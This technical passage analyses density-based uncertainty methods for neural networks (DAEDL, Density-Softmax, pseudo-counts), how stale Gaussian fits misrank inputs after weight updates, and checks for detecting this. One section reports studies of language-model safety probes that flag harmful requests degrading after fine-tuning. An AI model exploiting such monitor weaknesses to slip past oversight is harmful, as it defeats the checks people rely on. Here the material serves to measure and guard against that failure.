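An image at z = 30 lies nearly seven standard deviations from the dog mean. DAEDL would treat it as completely unfamiliar if the outlying training image were removed, but with that image included, the confidence is close to 100%. An engineer could replace the minimum with a low percentile of the training log densities, which no single image can move far, but then a known small share of the training images would get s(x) = 0.

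The typical dog also gets a lower factor than the typical cat, because the dog Gaussian is wider. This hardly changes the dog's confidence, because its logits are far apart, but confidence would drop on ordinary images from a class with widely spread features and logits that are closer together.

Clipping also gives every input below the training minimum the same output, including the images at 30 and 40. AUROC counts a tie between a familiar and an unfamiliar input as half a success, so these ties do not lower it when only unfamiliar inputs fall below the minimum. But DAEDL cannot rank those inputs by how unfamiliar they are.

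### Does confidence fall with distance?

Yoon and Kim prove that DAEDL is "distance aware", which they define as having some measure of uncertainty, such as the entropy of the class probabilities, that is a monotonic function of the average distance between an input's features and those of the training data. The proof assumes that s(x) falls as this average distance grows, which is false for features that lie between classes.

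Suppose a plane contains four tight, equally common clusters, centred at (3, 3), (3, −3), (−3, 3) and (−3, −3). The point (0, 0), where there is no data, is 4.24 from every cluster centre. The centre of one cluster is at distances 0, 6, 6 and 8.49 from the four centres, which average 5.12. The empty point is therefore closer to the data on average, so by the assumption it should get the higher s(x). But if each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both directions, the log density is −36.5 at the empty point and −1.8 at a cluster centre.

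The same problem arises with other layouts. The average distance to a set of points is a convex function, shaped like a single bowl, so a density that fell steadily as that distance grew could have only one peak. A useful fit to several well-separated classes has a peak for each class.

The proof has a second gap, which would remain even if the assumption held. It uses the fact that lowering s(x) raises the entropy when the logits stay the same, but the logits also change between inputs. In the cat and dog example without the freak image, moving from z = 10 to z = 13 increases the average distance to the data and lowers s(x) from 0.83 to 0.76, but the difference between the logits grows from 14 to 20. The product of s(x) and this difference rises from 11.7 to 15.2, so DAEDL becomes more certain as the image moves away from both classes.

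Yoon and Kim do show that the class probabilities become uniform as an input moves infinitely far from the training data, provided its features also move infinitely far. Real images have bounded pixel values, so for them this limit is only a guide. Their extension of distance awareness from features to inputs also requires residual blocks, which neither network in their experiments had. The case for DAEDL therefore rests on the results of those experiments.

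### Results and ablation

Yoon and Kim trained a network with three convolutional and three dense layers on the MNIST handwritten digits, and a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. They averaged their results over five runs and took most of the figures for competing methods from earlier papers. The table gives AUPR with familiar inputs as the positive class and the sum of the Dirichlet parameters as the score. I-EDL is an evidential variant that weights the classes during training by how informative their evidence is.

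| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Original evidential network | I-EDL | DAEDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Japanese characters | 96.31 | 98.33 | 99.92 |
| MNIST, pictures of clothing | 98.08 | 98.86 | 99.87 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 79.12 | 82.96 | 85.54 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 84.18 | 84.84 | 88.19 |

DAEDL also classified CIFAR-10 more accurately than I-EDL (91.11% against 89.20%) and had a Brier score of 14.27, against 22.84 for the next best method. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, summed over the classes, averaged over the inputs and here multiplied by 100, so lower is better. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the gain over plain softmax confidence was 1.4 to 2.7 points of AUPR, depending on how severe the corruption was.

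Scoring inputs by the top class probability instead of the total gave nearly identical results, such as 85.50 versus 85.54 on SVHN. The training penalty may explain this. If it drives every wrong-class logit to 0, the total and the top probability both depend only on s(x) times the largest logit, so they rank inputs in the same order. In that case, the Dirichlet distribution adds little to the scaled softmax for detection.

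Yoon and Kim added the components one at a time to separate their effects. In the CIFAR-10 results below, the last two columns show AUPR for detecting unfamiliar images.

| Version | Accuracy | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidential network | 83.55 | 79.12 | 84.18 |
| Exponential parameters | 88.59 | 80.45 | 83.67 |
| Exponential parameters and density | 88.59 | 85.04 | 87.50 |
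| Exponential parameters and spectral normalisation | 91.11 | 84.55 | 87.54 |
| All three (DAEDL) | 91.11 | 85.54 | 88.19 |

Adding the density left accuracy unchanged to two decimal places, as the formula implies. It raised AUPR by about four points without spectral normalisation but by one point or less with it. On SVHN, the one-point gain is smaller than the spread between runs (standard deviations of 0.9 and 1.4). On CIFAR-100, the gain of 0.65 is small but clear (standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1). Spectral normalisation and the new parameters therefore provide most of DAEDL's advantage on CIFAR-10 without the density.

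The pattern was different on MNIST, where the task was already easy and the density helped most. Spectral normalisation alone raised AUPR against Japanese characters only from 98.89 to 98.90, and adding the density raised it to 99.92.

Neither set of results includes the density on its own. The nearest comparison is from Mukhoti and colleagues, who used density alone on a VGG-16 with spectral normalisation and got an AUROC of 89.62 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. DAEDL's AUROC on the same pair was 89.24. The two networks were trained differently, so the small difference means little, but there is no sign that multiplying the density into the logits improves detection. The multiplication does produce a single output whose confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs.

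### Density-Softmax

*Density-Softmax* (Bui and Liu, 2023) had already proposed multiplying the logits by a density. Its probabilities are softmax(p(z) · logits), where p(z) is the density, not its logarithm, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The difference matters in high dimensions. With 512 features, log density within a Gaussian class has a standard deviation of 16, which corresponds to a nine-million-fold ratio in density. Dividing by the largest density would leave almost every familiar image with a factor near 0, so the rescaling has to compress the range in some way. DAEDL does this by taking the logarithm.

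Training has three stages. The first trains the whole network with a penalty that pushes the size of the features' gradient with respect to the input towards 1, which serves the same purpose as spectral normalisation. The second freezes the features and fits a normalising flow to them. The third retrains the final layer with the density already multiplied into its logits. If the density halves the logits for most familiar images, the final layer can learn logits twice as large and restore the confidence of its predictions. DAEDL has no such stage, so its predictions on those images remain less confident than the network was trained to make them.

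Bui and Liu measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting predictions into bins by confidence. The table shows results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten training runs.

| Method | Calibration error | Calibration error on corrupted images | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 2.3% | 15.3% | 76.1% |
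| Deep deterministic uncertainty | 2.4% | 15.3% | 76.0% |
| Ensemble | 1.0% | 8.7% | 77.9% |
| Density-Softmax | 1.0% | 6.0% | 79.2% |

Deep deterministic uncertainty keeps its density separate from the softmax output, so its calibration was no better than an ordinary network's in a test that left out its optional temperature scaling. Density-Softmax matched or beat the ensemble's calibration with a quarter of the parameters, and its predictions took less than 1% longer than an ordinary network's. On corrupted ImageNet images, its calibration error was 4.2%, compared with 4.7% for the ensemble and 10.3% for ordinary softmax.

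Much of the extra accuracy comes from the features, while the density mainly improves calibration. Removing the gradient penalty cut accuracy on severely blurred images from 91.2% to 78.6%. Removing the density raised the calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 images from about 1% to 3%.

Density-Softmax's gains in detecting unfamiliar inputs were mixed. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, with SVHN as the unfamiliar data, its AUPR was 91.0, above ordinary softmax (88.2) and deep deterministic uncertainty (89.0) but below SNGP (92.3), which replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process. With CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, Density-Softmax scored 80.4, SNGP 80.1 and deep deterministic uncertainty 79.7. Yoon and Kim cite Density-Softmax and reuse part of its theory but did not use it as a baseline.

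The theory is weaker than the experiments. Bui and Liu treat it as proven that density falls as the average distance to the training features grows, which Yoon and Kim later stated as an assumption. The four clusters are a counterexample here too. Bui and Liu also state a theorem that if softmax is overconfident in every bin, multiplying the logits by the density cannot increase the calibration error. This requires a limit on how far confidence falls. Suppose a two-class network has 81% confidence on every input and is right 80% of the time. A density factor of 0.1 lowers its confidence to 54%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 1 point to 26. Retraining the final layer can correct this on familiar inputs, but the theorem does not assume any retraining.

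They also describe their output as the best possible prediction for someone who knows nothing about the unfamiliar inputs and wants to limit the worst-case error. The solution they cite averages the usual class probabilities, weighted by the probability that the input is familiar, with uniform probabilities, weighted by the probability that it is not. Multiplying the logits by the probability of familiarity gives the same answer only when that probability is 0 or 1. With logits (4, 1, 0) and a probability of 0.5, the average gives the top class a probability of 0.63, while scaling the logits gives 0.74.

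### Density-informed pseudo-counts

Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, apply the density to the evidence and leave the logits alone. They start from a flaw in the usual evidential training loss, which balances fit to the labels against a penalty for departing from a prior Dirichlet distribution. They proved that the ideal solution has parameters

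α + ν · P(class | x)

where α is the prior and ν is the inverse of the weight on the penalty. The class probabilities add up to 1, so the total is the same for every input, and the engineer sets it by choosing the penalty. It does not depend on how many training examples there were or how close they lay. To check this, they trained a network on 100,000 points from two well-separated Gaussians and recorded the number of classes divided by the total. The theory predicts 0.667 for ν = 1 and 0.020 for ν = 100, and the network's averages matched both. The proof covers a loss based on log probabilities, so it does not apply directly to the squared-error loss in DAEDL.

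Their remedy replaces the constant ν with a count. Among n training examples, the number expected in a small region around x is proportional to n times the density there, and a fraction P(class | x) of them belong to each class. The Dirichlet parameters become:

αₖ + n · density(x) · P(class k | x)

Posterior Networks also build their parameters from density-based counts, but they learn a separate density for each class. Carlotti and colleagues train the classifier and the density separately, so their method works with any classifier, including a random forest.

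If the prior is 1 for each of K classes and N is n times the density, the average class probabilities are a weighted average of the classifier's own probabilities, with weight N/(N + K), and uniform probabilities, with the remaining weight. Bui and Liu cite this kind of average as the best worst-case prediction. For the input with logits (4, 1, 0), N = 3 gives the top class a probability of 0.63, and N = 100 gives 0.92. As in DAEDL, the predicted class does not change while the density is positive. But the total is K + N whatever the logits are, so the evidence depends only on familiarity. The total also grows with the size of the training set, and Carlotti and colleagues proved that the Dirichlet distribution converges to the true class probabilities as n increases, provided both estimates converge to the true values.

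Log densities below −1,000 become 0 when a computer exponentiates them, so Carlotti and colleagues first subtract the training mean from each log density and divide by the training standard deviation. This scale is far less sensitive to one extreme image than DAEDL's, which uses the minimum and maximum. However, the rescaled value is not literally a count, and it no longer converges to the true density as the theorem requires.

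With this choice, inputs that are only moderately unfamiliar keep nearly all their confidence. On CIFAR-10, n is 40,000 and K is 10, so an input with an average log density gets a total of 40,010. The uniform probabilities reach half the weight only when N falls to 10, which requires a log density 8.3 standard deviations below the training mean.

The CIFAR-10 experiments fitted a Gaussian with its own covariance to each class, using the 640 features of a wide residual network with spectral normalisation. Carlotti and colleagues also reran DAEDL. The last two columns show a Brier score on unfamiliar images that treats uniform probabilities as the correct answer, so a uniform prediction scores 0 and a completely certain one scores 0.9.

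| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | Brier, SVHN | Brier, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAEDL | 88.79 | 86.06 | 83.23 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Density-informed pseudo-counts | 95.03 | 96.60 | 90.02 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96.14 | 96.28 | 90.72 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

This is not a fair test of the two formulas, because the networks differed and probably account for most of the difference in detection. DAEDL kept its own VGG-16, while the pseudo-counts and the ensemble used the much stronger residual network. DAEDL's AUROC was also about three points below the figure Yoon and Kim published. Mukhoti and colleagues had already reached a higher AUROC than the pseudo-counts on both datasets, using only the density of a wide residual network's features.

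The ablation by Carlotti and colleagues supports this reading. Replacing the classifier's probabilities with a constant left AUROC unchanged, at 96.86 on SVHN and 90.00 on CIFAR-100 in that run. Removing the density reduced it to about 50. Both results follow from the formula, because the total contains the density and not the classifier's output. The new formula changes how confident the predictions are, but it detects unfamiliar inputs only as well as the underlying density does.

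On MNIST, both methods had an AUROC above 99.8 on each OOD dataset, but DAEDL had a worse Brier score on familiar digits. It scored 0.0225, while R-EDL, another evidential variant, scored 0.0113 with practically the same accuracy (99.40% versus 99.37%). DAEDL's scaling would produce this gap if many ordinary digits get a density factor well below 1. There was no such gap on CIFAR-10.

A third experiment used spectra from the LAMOST telescope, with galaxies and quasars as the familiar classes and stars as the unfamiliar one. AUROC was 67.89 for the pseudo-counts, 57.48 for DAEDL and 74.25 for the ensemble. DAEDL's accuracy of 77.06% equals the share of quasars, so it had learned to classify everything as a quasar. The density does not change the predicted class, so the failure must come from DAEDL's network, which Carlotti and colleagues had to adapt to spectra, or from its training.

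They also tested how much the density's scale and accuracy matter. Multiplying the density by anything from 0.1 to 10 left AUROC on CIFAR-10 unchanged, because it doesn't change the order of the inputs. But it did change confidence. As the multiplier increased, the Brier score on CIFAR-100 images rose from 0.21 to 0.42, while the score on familiar images improved from 0.115 to 0.092. The scale therefore doesn't matter for detection, but anyone who reads the output as a probability has to choose how much caution on unfamiliar inputs to give up for more confidence on familiar ones.

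The accuracy test added random noise to each input's standardised log density. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowered AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 90.10 to 89.25, and a standard deviation of 5 lowered it to 80.02. This noise was independent for each input, so it did not shift scores systematically, whereas a fit to outdated features can raise or lower the density of a whole class at once.

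## How a fit made on old features ranks inputs wrongly

Updating a network's weights changes its features but not the stored class means and covariances, so every distance computed afterwards contains an error. The error differs between inputs even when all their features move by the same amount. An input that used to score as less familiar than another can therefore score as more familiar after the update.

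### The error in the squared distance

Let z be the features of an input x before the update and z + δ(x) its features afterwards, so that δ(x) is the drift. A stale fit compares the new features with the old mean and covariance of class k:

(z + δ − μₖ)ᵀ Sₖ⁻¹ (z + δ − μₖ) = dₖ² + 2(z − μₖ)ᵀ Sₖ⁻¹ δ + δᵀ Sₖ⁻¹ δ

The first term on the right is the squared distance before the update. The cross term depends on where the input was, and is positive if the drift points the same way as the input's deviation from the class mean and negative if it points the opposite way. The quadratic term is the squared length of the drift, measured in the class's standard deviations. If every input drifts by the same vector, the quadratic term is the same for all of them, so only the cross term can change their order by distance to that class.

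Both extra terms are largest along directions in which the class hardly varies, because the inverse covariance divides by the variance. A drift of 0.1 adds a quadratic term of 0.01 where the class has a standard deviation of 1, and 100 where it has a standard deviation of 0.01. In some networks, these directions are also the most useful for detecting OOD inputs. *Transfer Learning Gaussian Anomaly Detection by Fine-tuning Representations* (2021) cites Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), who found that the feature combinations with low variance in the familiar data were the ones that distinguished OOD inputs. Ren and colleagues found the opposite in their network, where the low-variance directions carried almost no signal. In a network like theirs, drift along these directions only adds more noise to the score.

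The triangle inequality limits how much drift can reorder inputs. With a shared covariance, drift changes an input's Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class by at most the length of the drift, measured in the same metric. Suppose one input is at distance 3 and another at distance 10, and neither drifts by more than 2. Afterwards the first is at most 5 away and the second at least 8, so their order stays the same. But an input that started at distance 5 could swap places with the one at 3.

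Inputs close to the familiar data are therefore most at risk, which fits the claim by Mohammed and colleagues that drift leads to misranked near-boundary and near-OOD inputs. Far-OOD inputs are safer unless their own features drift a long way. Ordinary training doesn't directly limit that drift, because it computes its loss only on familiar inputs.

### An example with two classes

Suppose a network has a single feature. Two equally common classes have means of 0 and 6, both with a variance of 1, and an engineer fits the Gaussians. Further training then moves the second class's mean to 8 and leaves its variance and the first class unchanged. The table shows a typical member of the second class and an unfamiliar input in the gap between the classes. The feature value of each rises by 2. All distances are to the second class, which is the nearer class for both inputs.

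| | Typical member | Input in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Feature before the update | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| Feature after the update | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| Squared distance before the update | 0.25 | 4.84 |
| Cross term | +2 | −8.8 |
| Quadratic term | +4 | +4 |
| Squared distance under the stale fit | 6.25 | 0.04 |
| Squared distance after a refit | 0.25 | 4.84 |

The unfamiliar input now lies almost exactly on the old class mean, so the stale fit gives it nearly the highest possible density for the class. About 98% of the real members have a lower density than it does under the stale fit, compared with only about 3% after a refit. An input at 20 would look unfamiliar under both fits, with a squared distance of 196 before the refit and 144 after it.

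The density factor in DAEDL, Yoon and Kim's method, has the same error. Suppose the least typical training image was four standard deviations from its class mean, so that s(x) is roughly 1 − dₖ²/16 for the nearer class. The stale fit gives the typical member a factor of 0.61 and the unfamiliar input a factor of 1.00, so DAEDL lowers its confidence on the typical member instead of the unfamiliar input. Refitting and recomputing the scale changes the factors to 0.98 and 0.70. The stale fit also gives a factor of 0 to the roughly 2% of the second class's members that are above 10.

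### Small shifts in many features

With hundreds of features, a shift that is hard to notice in any one of them can do more damage than this. Suppose a class has 512 independent Gaussian features and each shifts by half a standard deviation. The old and new distributions of any single feature still overlap by 80%, but each feature adds 0.25 to the quadratic term, for a total of 128. The negative log density contains half the squared distance, so it rises by 64 nats on average (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm). Before the shift, its standard deviation within the class was only 16 nats. The cross term averages to zero over the class and widens that spread to about 20 nats.

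A shift of c standard deviations in each of m features adds mc²/2 nats to the average score, while the score's normal spread is √(m/2) nats. This increase is proportional to the number of features, but the spread grows only with the square root of that number. At 512 features, a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in each is enough to move the average by the normal spread.

Assuming independence is harmless, because the principal directions of any Gaussian class are independent and the same sum applies along them. The Gaussian assumption matters more. Müller and Hein found that real feature vectors vary greatly in length, so the log densities of familiar images can spread over much more than 16 nats, which makes a change of 64 nats less extreme.

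Whether the loss of 64 nats spoils the ranking depends on how the features of the unfamiliar inputs change. Suppose a near-OOD group has the same spread as the class and a mean 8 standard deviations away, or about a third of a standard deviation in each feature. The half-unit shift has a total length of 11.3 standard deviations. The table gives the stale fit's approximate AUROC when different groups move by that amount.

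| What moves | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 91 |
| Both groups, at right angles to the line between them | 87 |
| Both groups, in the direction from the unfamiliar mean to the familiar one | 1 |
| Only the familiar inputs | 11 |
| Only the unfamiliar inputs, at right angles to the same line | over 99.9 |

The familiar inputs' scores fall by the same 64 nats in three of these cases, yet AUROC ranges from 1 to 87. The ranking hardly worsens if both groups move together in a direction unrelated to the one that separates them. Two random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly always unrelated in this way. The ranking reverses if the familiar inputs move and the unfamiliar ones stay put, or if the drift carries the unfamiliar ones towards the old class mean. In the last row, the stale fit does better than the original detector by luck.

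DAEDL's confidence falls even where the ranking stays correct, because it multiplies the logits by s(x), which is scaled using the log densities of the old training features. With 47,500 training images from this Gaussian, the highest and lowest log densities would be about 135 nats apart, and an image of average density would get an s(x) of 0.54. After the shift, the average image gets 0.07, and s(x) is clipped to 0 for about a third of familiar images. For the average image, if the logits are (4, 1, 0), the top probability falls from 0.76 to 0.39. All classes tie on the clipped images, so accuracy also falls unless the software takes the class from the unscaled logits. A shift of one standard deviation per feature would clip s(x) to 0 for practically every familiar image.

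The stale Gaussians may still classify well. With a shared covariance, the quadratic term is the same for every class and cancels in any comparison between two classes. The distances to classes 1 and 2 then differ by their old difference plus

2(μ₂ − μ₁)ᵀ S⁻¹ δ

which depends only on the part of the drift that lies along one direction. Drift in the other directions leaves the choice between the two classes unchanged, but it still lowers the density. A test that assigns images to the nearest stored mean can therefore give good accuracy after the density has become useless.

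### What a refit can restore

Suppose the update changes the features of every input by the same invertible affine map, so that the new features are Az + b for an invertible matrix A and a vector b. This includes shifts, rotations and any stretching that does not flatten a direction completely. A refit then gives class k the mean Aμₖ + b and the covariance ASₖAᵀ. An input's deviation from its new class mean is A(z − μₖ), and its squared distance is:

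(z − μₖ)ᵀ Aᵀ (A Sₖ Aᵀ)⁻¹ A (z − μₖ) = (z − μₖ)ᵀ Sₖ⁻¹ (z − μₖ) = dₖ²

The inverse in the middle equals (Aᵀ)⁻¹Sₖ⁻¹A⁻¹, so every A cancels and the distance is the same as before the update. Refitting multiplies the determinant of each covariance by (det A)², which divides every class density by |det A|. The class weights do not change, so the log density of every input falls by the constant ln |det A|, and the ranking stays the same. The refit also leaves every value of s(x) unchanged, because the training minimum and maximum fall by the same constant.

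The proof uses plain averages for the means and covariances. Shrinking the covariance towards a multiple of the identity matrix makes the proof fail for most stretches, though shifts, rotations and uniform scaling still cancel. Dividing each vector by its length makes the proof fail for shifts.

Refitting does not guarantee the same ranking after a non-linear change. Suppose a class's feature z is Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the update replaces z with eᶻ. The new mean is 1.65 and the new standard deviation is 2.16. An unusual input at −3 moves to 0.05, which is 0.74 standard deviations from the new mean. A more ordinary input at 1.5 moves to 4.48, which is 1.31 standard deviations away. The refit therefore ranks the unusual input as more familiar. A more flexible density would not help, since even the exact density of the new features gives this order. The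 map squeezes the space around −3, which raises the density there, and stretches the space around 1.5, which lowers it.

Some updates also destroy information. If a class has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on some feature, and the update replaces negative values with 0, an input at −5 goes from seven standard deviations from the mean to about two. The refitted Gaussian gives it the same score as any other input that was below zero.

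Detection can also get worse when the features of familiar inputs stay exactly where they were but those of unfamiliar inputs move into one of the classes. Refitting does not help, because it uses only training images and so returns the same Gaussians. The new features are at fault here, since the old fit still matches the training images.

To isolate the effect of a stale fit, an experiment needs to score the same inputs in three ways:

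- the original network with its own Gaussians
- the updated network with the original Gaussians
- the updated network with refitted Gaussians

The two scores from the updated network differ only because one uses the stale fit. Comparing the two scores that use matching Gaussians shows how much the new features themselves help or hurt.

### Is DAEDL's density stale?

Mohammed and colleagues object to DAEDL, whose density they describe as fixed during training. Yoon and Kim's published algorithms for DAEDL fit the Gaussians only after training ends, so the method avoids this problem. The training loss doesn't use the density either, because the Dirichlet parameters during training are the exponentials of the unscaled logits.

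Mohammed and colleagues are right that a density fitted after training cannot influence which features the network learns. This is a reason to expect worse features for detection, even when the fit is up to date.

DAEDL as published therefore has a stale fit only if someone updates the weights later or fits the Gaussians too early. Fitting them too early could happen by accident. Yoon and Kim used early stopping, which ends training when the loss on held-out images stops improving, and software for this often then restores the best earlier weights. An engineer who collects the features before this step fits the Gaussians to features from the wrong network.

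Mohammed and colleagues do not test the objection, because they do not update the backbone (the part of the network that computes the features) after the fit in any of their experiments. They report better detection of unfamiliar images than DAEDL, but the networks differ in architecture and training loss. Their tests on corrupted images change the features by changing the inputs, and DAEDL scored higher on these. Its AUPR was 92.43 on corrupted digits, against 90.36 for GEM-FI, their full method. On CIFAR-10 images at the second of five levels of corruption, it was 63.23 against 59.39. They say they designed their method to detect inputs with little support in the training data and did not optimise it for gradual corruption of familiar images.

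GEM-FI also uses a Gaussian mixture, fitted to the training features, to scale the evidence. The pseudocode applies it during the training pass, while the features are still changing. Unless the software keeps refitting the mixture during training, the objection applies to this part of GEM-FI more directly than to DAEDL.

### Measurements before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change the features a lot. Uppaal, Hu and Li (*Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, 2023) computed Mahalanobis scores from RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, before and after training it further to classify text. They estimated new means and a new covariance for each version, so their results show the effect of the changed features when the fit is up to date. The table gives AUROC before fine-tuning and after ten passes through the training data.

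| Familiar and unfamiliar text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, sentence pairs from a reasoning test | 100.0 | 94.5 |
| Film reviews from IMDB, film reviews from another dataset | 99.6 | 89.3 |
| News stories, news stories on other topics | 55.0 | 87.7 |

Before fine-tuning, the network grouped texts by their source or style, so text from another source was easy to spot, but an unfamiliar topic from the same source was almost impossible to spot. Fine-tuning split the familiar texts into separate classes. After one pass through the newsgroup posts, the average angle between the class means grew from 1.5 to 91 degrees. Texts from other sources then tended to fall between the classes, where the Mahalanobis score was less effective at detecting them.

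If fine-tuning had changed the features only by an invertible affine map, none of these AUROC figures would have changed. It must therefore have altered the features in ways that a refit cannot reverse, which helped in one of the three tests and hurt in the other two. The plain Mahalanobis score also improved after fine-tuning for the vision transformer that Ren and colleagues tested.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of a stale detector, although its detector was a linear probe and not a density. A linear probe scores an input by a weighted sum of its activations, and developers use such probes inside language models to flag harmful requests or private information. Duan trained probes for four such tasks on two models, with two billion and seven billion parameters, and froze the probes. Duan then updated the models and scored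 the same test prompts again, which gave 2,520 combinations of model, task, update, layer and training sample.

Some of the updates quantized the model, storing the weights (and in some versions the activations) at lower precision. Others used LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. QLoRA does the same on a quantized model.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost 5 points or more | Probes that ended below 70 |
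|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.2 to −0.6 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −3.7 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −5.7 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The probes still worked after quantization, which is unsurprising because quantization aims to preserve what the network computes. Merging the LoRA matrices into the weights gave almost the same AUROC losses as keeping them separate, so the way the model was served did not cause the losses. Duan also retrained probes on the updated activations in 42 cases, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Most of the loss in those cases therefore came from using the old probes, since the updated activations still contained the information that new ones needed.

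The losses varied widely by task. Probes for private information lost at least 5 points in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that distinguish safe prompts from similar unsafe ones. Duan suggests that private details may occupy low-variance directions, which fine-tuning displaces more easily. This would fit the derivation above, but Duan did not measure which directions moved. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions also trained the model to rewrite text containing private information, which could explain part of the difference.

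These results probably understate the risk to a Gaussian density. Drift changes a probe's score by a weighted sum of the drift's components, so if all inputs move by the same vector, every score changes equally and AUROC stays the same. The losses Duan measured must therefore come from inputs that moved by different amounts. A Gaussian density is sensitive to both that kind of drift and a uniform shift. It also adds up the error over every direction, while a probe depends on only one.

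Rankings held up better in other work on probes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes a concurrent study of probes that predict a vision-language model's errors. Further training mostly added a constant to those probes' scores, which preserved the rankings but left the probabilities miscalibrated. The paper's own model of how scores change has to include a change in their spread as well as a shift. Either change could distort DAEDL's confidence, which depends on a minimum and maximum recorded before the update.

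*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that tools built on a base model often still work on its chat version. One such tool is a learned dictionary, which splits activations into reusable components. In three model families, dictionaries from the base model reconstructed the chat model's activations only 7% to 8% worse. In another model, Gemma v1 2B, the reconstruction was poor. Even good average reconstruction is weak evidence that a Gaussian density will still work, because the average can be good despite errors in low-variance directions, where a small error changes the density most.

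None of these studies scores an updated network's features with Gaussians fitted before the update, so none measures how much a stale fit worsens a density score. The closest tests use networks that learn new classes in stages and keep their stored Gaussians while the features change.

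## Checking whether a fit still matches the network

After updating a network, an engineer can quickly check whether the stored Gaussians still describe its features. This requires a few thousand labelled familiar images that were not used in training or in fitting the Gaussians. The engineer scores these images with the old network and its Gaussians to get a baseline, then scores them again with the new network and the same Gaussians.

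### Four checks on held-out images

1. Average the squared Mahalanobis distance from each image to the stored mean of its true class. For a matching fit, this is close to the number of features.
2. Find the false-alarm rate, which is the share of held-out images that the detector flags at the threshold chosen before the update.
3. If the density scales the confidence, as in the method by Yoon and Kim, count the images whose density factor s(x) is 0.
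4. Refit the Gaussians on current features and compute the rank correlation between the stale and refitted scores. It is 1 if both put the images in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

Each check should cover every class separately, as well as images near a decision boundary, such as the 10% with the smallest gap between their two largest logits.

The earlier one-feature example shows why. The two classes had means of 0 and 6 and a variance of 1, and the update moved the second mean to 8. Suppose the old threshold flagged the 5% of familiar images that were more than 1.96 standard deviations from the nearer class mean, and that s(x) reached 0 at four standard deviations. The near-boundary images are those with a feature value between 2 and 6 after the update, about 2% of the total.

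| Held-out images | Mean squared distance | False alarms | s(x) = 0 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 1.0 | 5% | under 0.01% | 1.0 |
| Second class | 5.0 | 52% | 2% | 0.0 |
| Both classes | 3.0 | 28% | 1% | 0.3 |
| Near the boundary | 3.0 | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |

One class is unaffected and the other has lost its ranking completely, but the overall averages don't show this. The false-alarm rate near the boundary is also misleading. A refit would flag every image there, because each is at least two standard deviations from its class mean. The stale fit flags only the half that belong to the first class, because the others now lie close to the old mean of the second class. Unfamiliar inputs in that part of the gap would also pass, so a drop in false alarms near the boundary can be as bad a sign as a rise elsewhere.

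### Reading the results

The mean squared distance is the most sensitive of the four checks. For 512 Gaussian features, the squared distance has a standard deviation of 32, so its average over 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1. Shifting every feature by a tenth of its standard deviation raises the average by about 5, which the check detects easily. That increase would barely change the ranking because it is small compared with 32, so an engineer should compare any increase with the standard deviation of the distance rather than with the standard error.

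The baseline matters because even a matching fit rarely gives an average squared distance of exactly 512, the number of features, on held-out images. With a separate covariance per class, each estimated from 5,000 images, the expected average is about 570. With one covariance estimated from 50,000 images, it is about 517. On the training images, the average equals the number of features exactly, whatever their distribution, because the distances use the covariance of those same images. A correct average is therefore no evidence that the features are Gaussian. Checking that requires the tests of vector length, quantiles and class variances that Müller and Hein ran.

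Some drift leaves the average squared distance unchanged. If a feature's variance halves while its mean moves by 0.71 standard deviations, the average squared deviation is still 1. A large change in one direction can also barely change the total. If the squared deviation in one of 512 directions rises from 1 to 20, the total rises by less than 4%. Recording the average deviation and the average squared deviation along each principal direction reveals both problems. The distance should be to the true class, because an image that has drifted towards the wrong class can have a small distance to the nearest one.

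The false-alarm rate shows how drift affects the detector in practice, but changing the threshold can restore the rate without repairing the fit. In the example, moving the threshold to 3.29 standard deviations brings the overall rate back to 5%. The detector then flags about 10% of the second class and almost none of the first. It can also no longer flag unfamiliar inputs between the two old means, because no point there is more than 3 standard deviations from the nearer one.

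The share of images with s(x) = 0 responds only to severe drift. In the table, it is 2% for a class with 52% false alarms. But its baseline is close to zero, so even a handful of such images among a thousand is a warning. It cannot reveal drift that makes inputs look more familiar, which the engineer can check for by counting the images with s(x) = 1.

Computing the rank correlation requires a refit, which would usually replace the stale fit anyway, so the check is more useful for learning which kinds of update make a refit necessary. Two refits on different halves of the training set will not agree perfectly, so their correlation gives a realistic upper limit for the correlation between the stale fit and a refit. A low correlation among typical images may be harmless if both fits score every unfamiliar input far below those images.

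If a fit fails these checks and a refit restores the baseline, the original fit was stale. If the refit also gives a much higher average on held-out images than on training images, the network's features differ between the two sets, which often indicates overfitting. None of the four checks uses unfamiliar inputs, so a detector can pass them all and still miss unfamiliar inputs.

### When the features cannot separate the inputs

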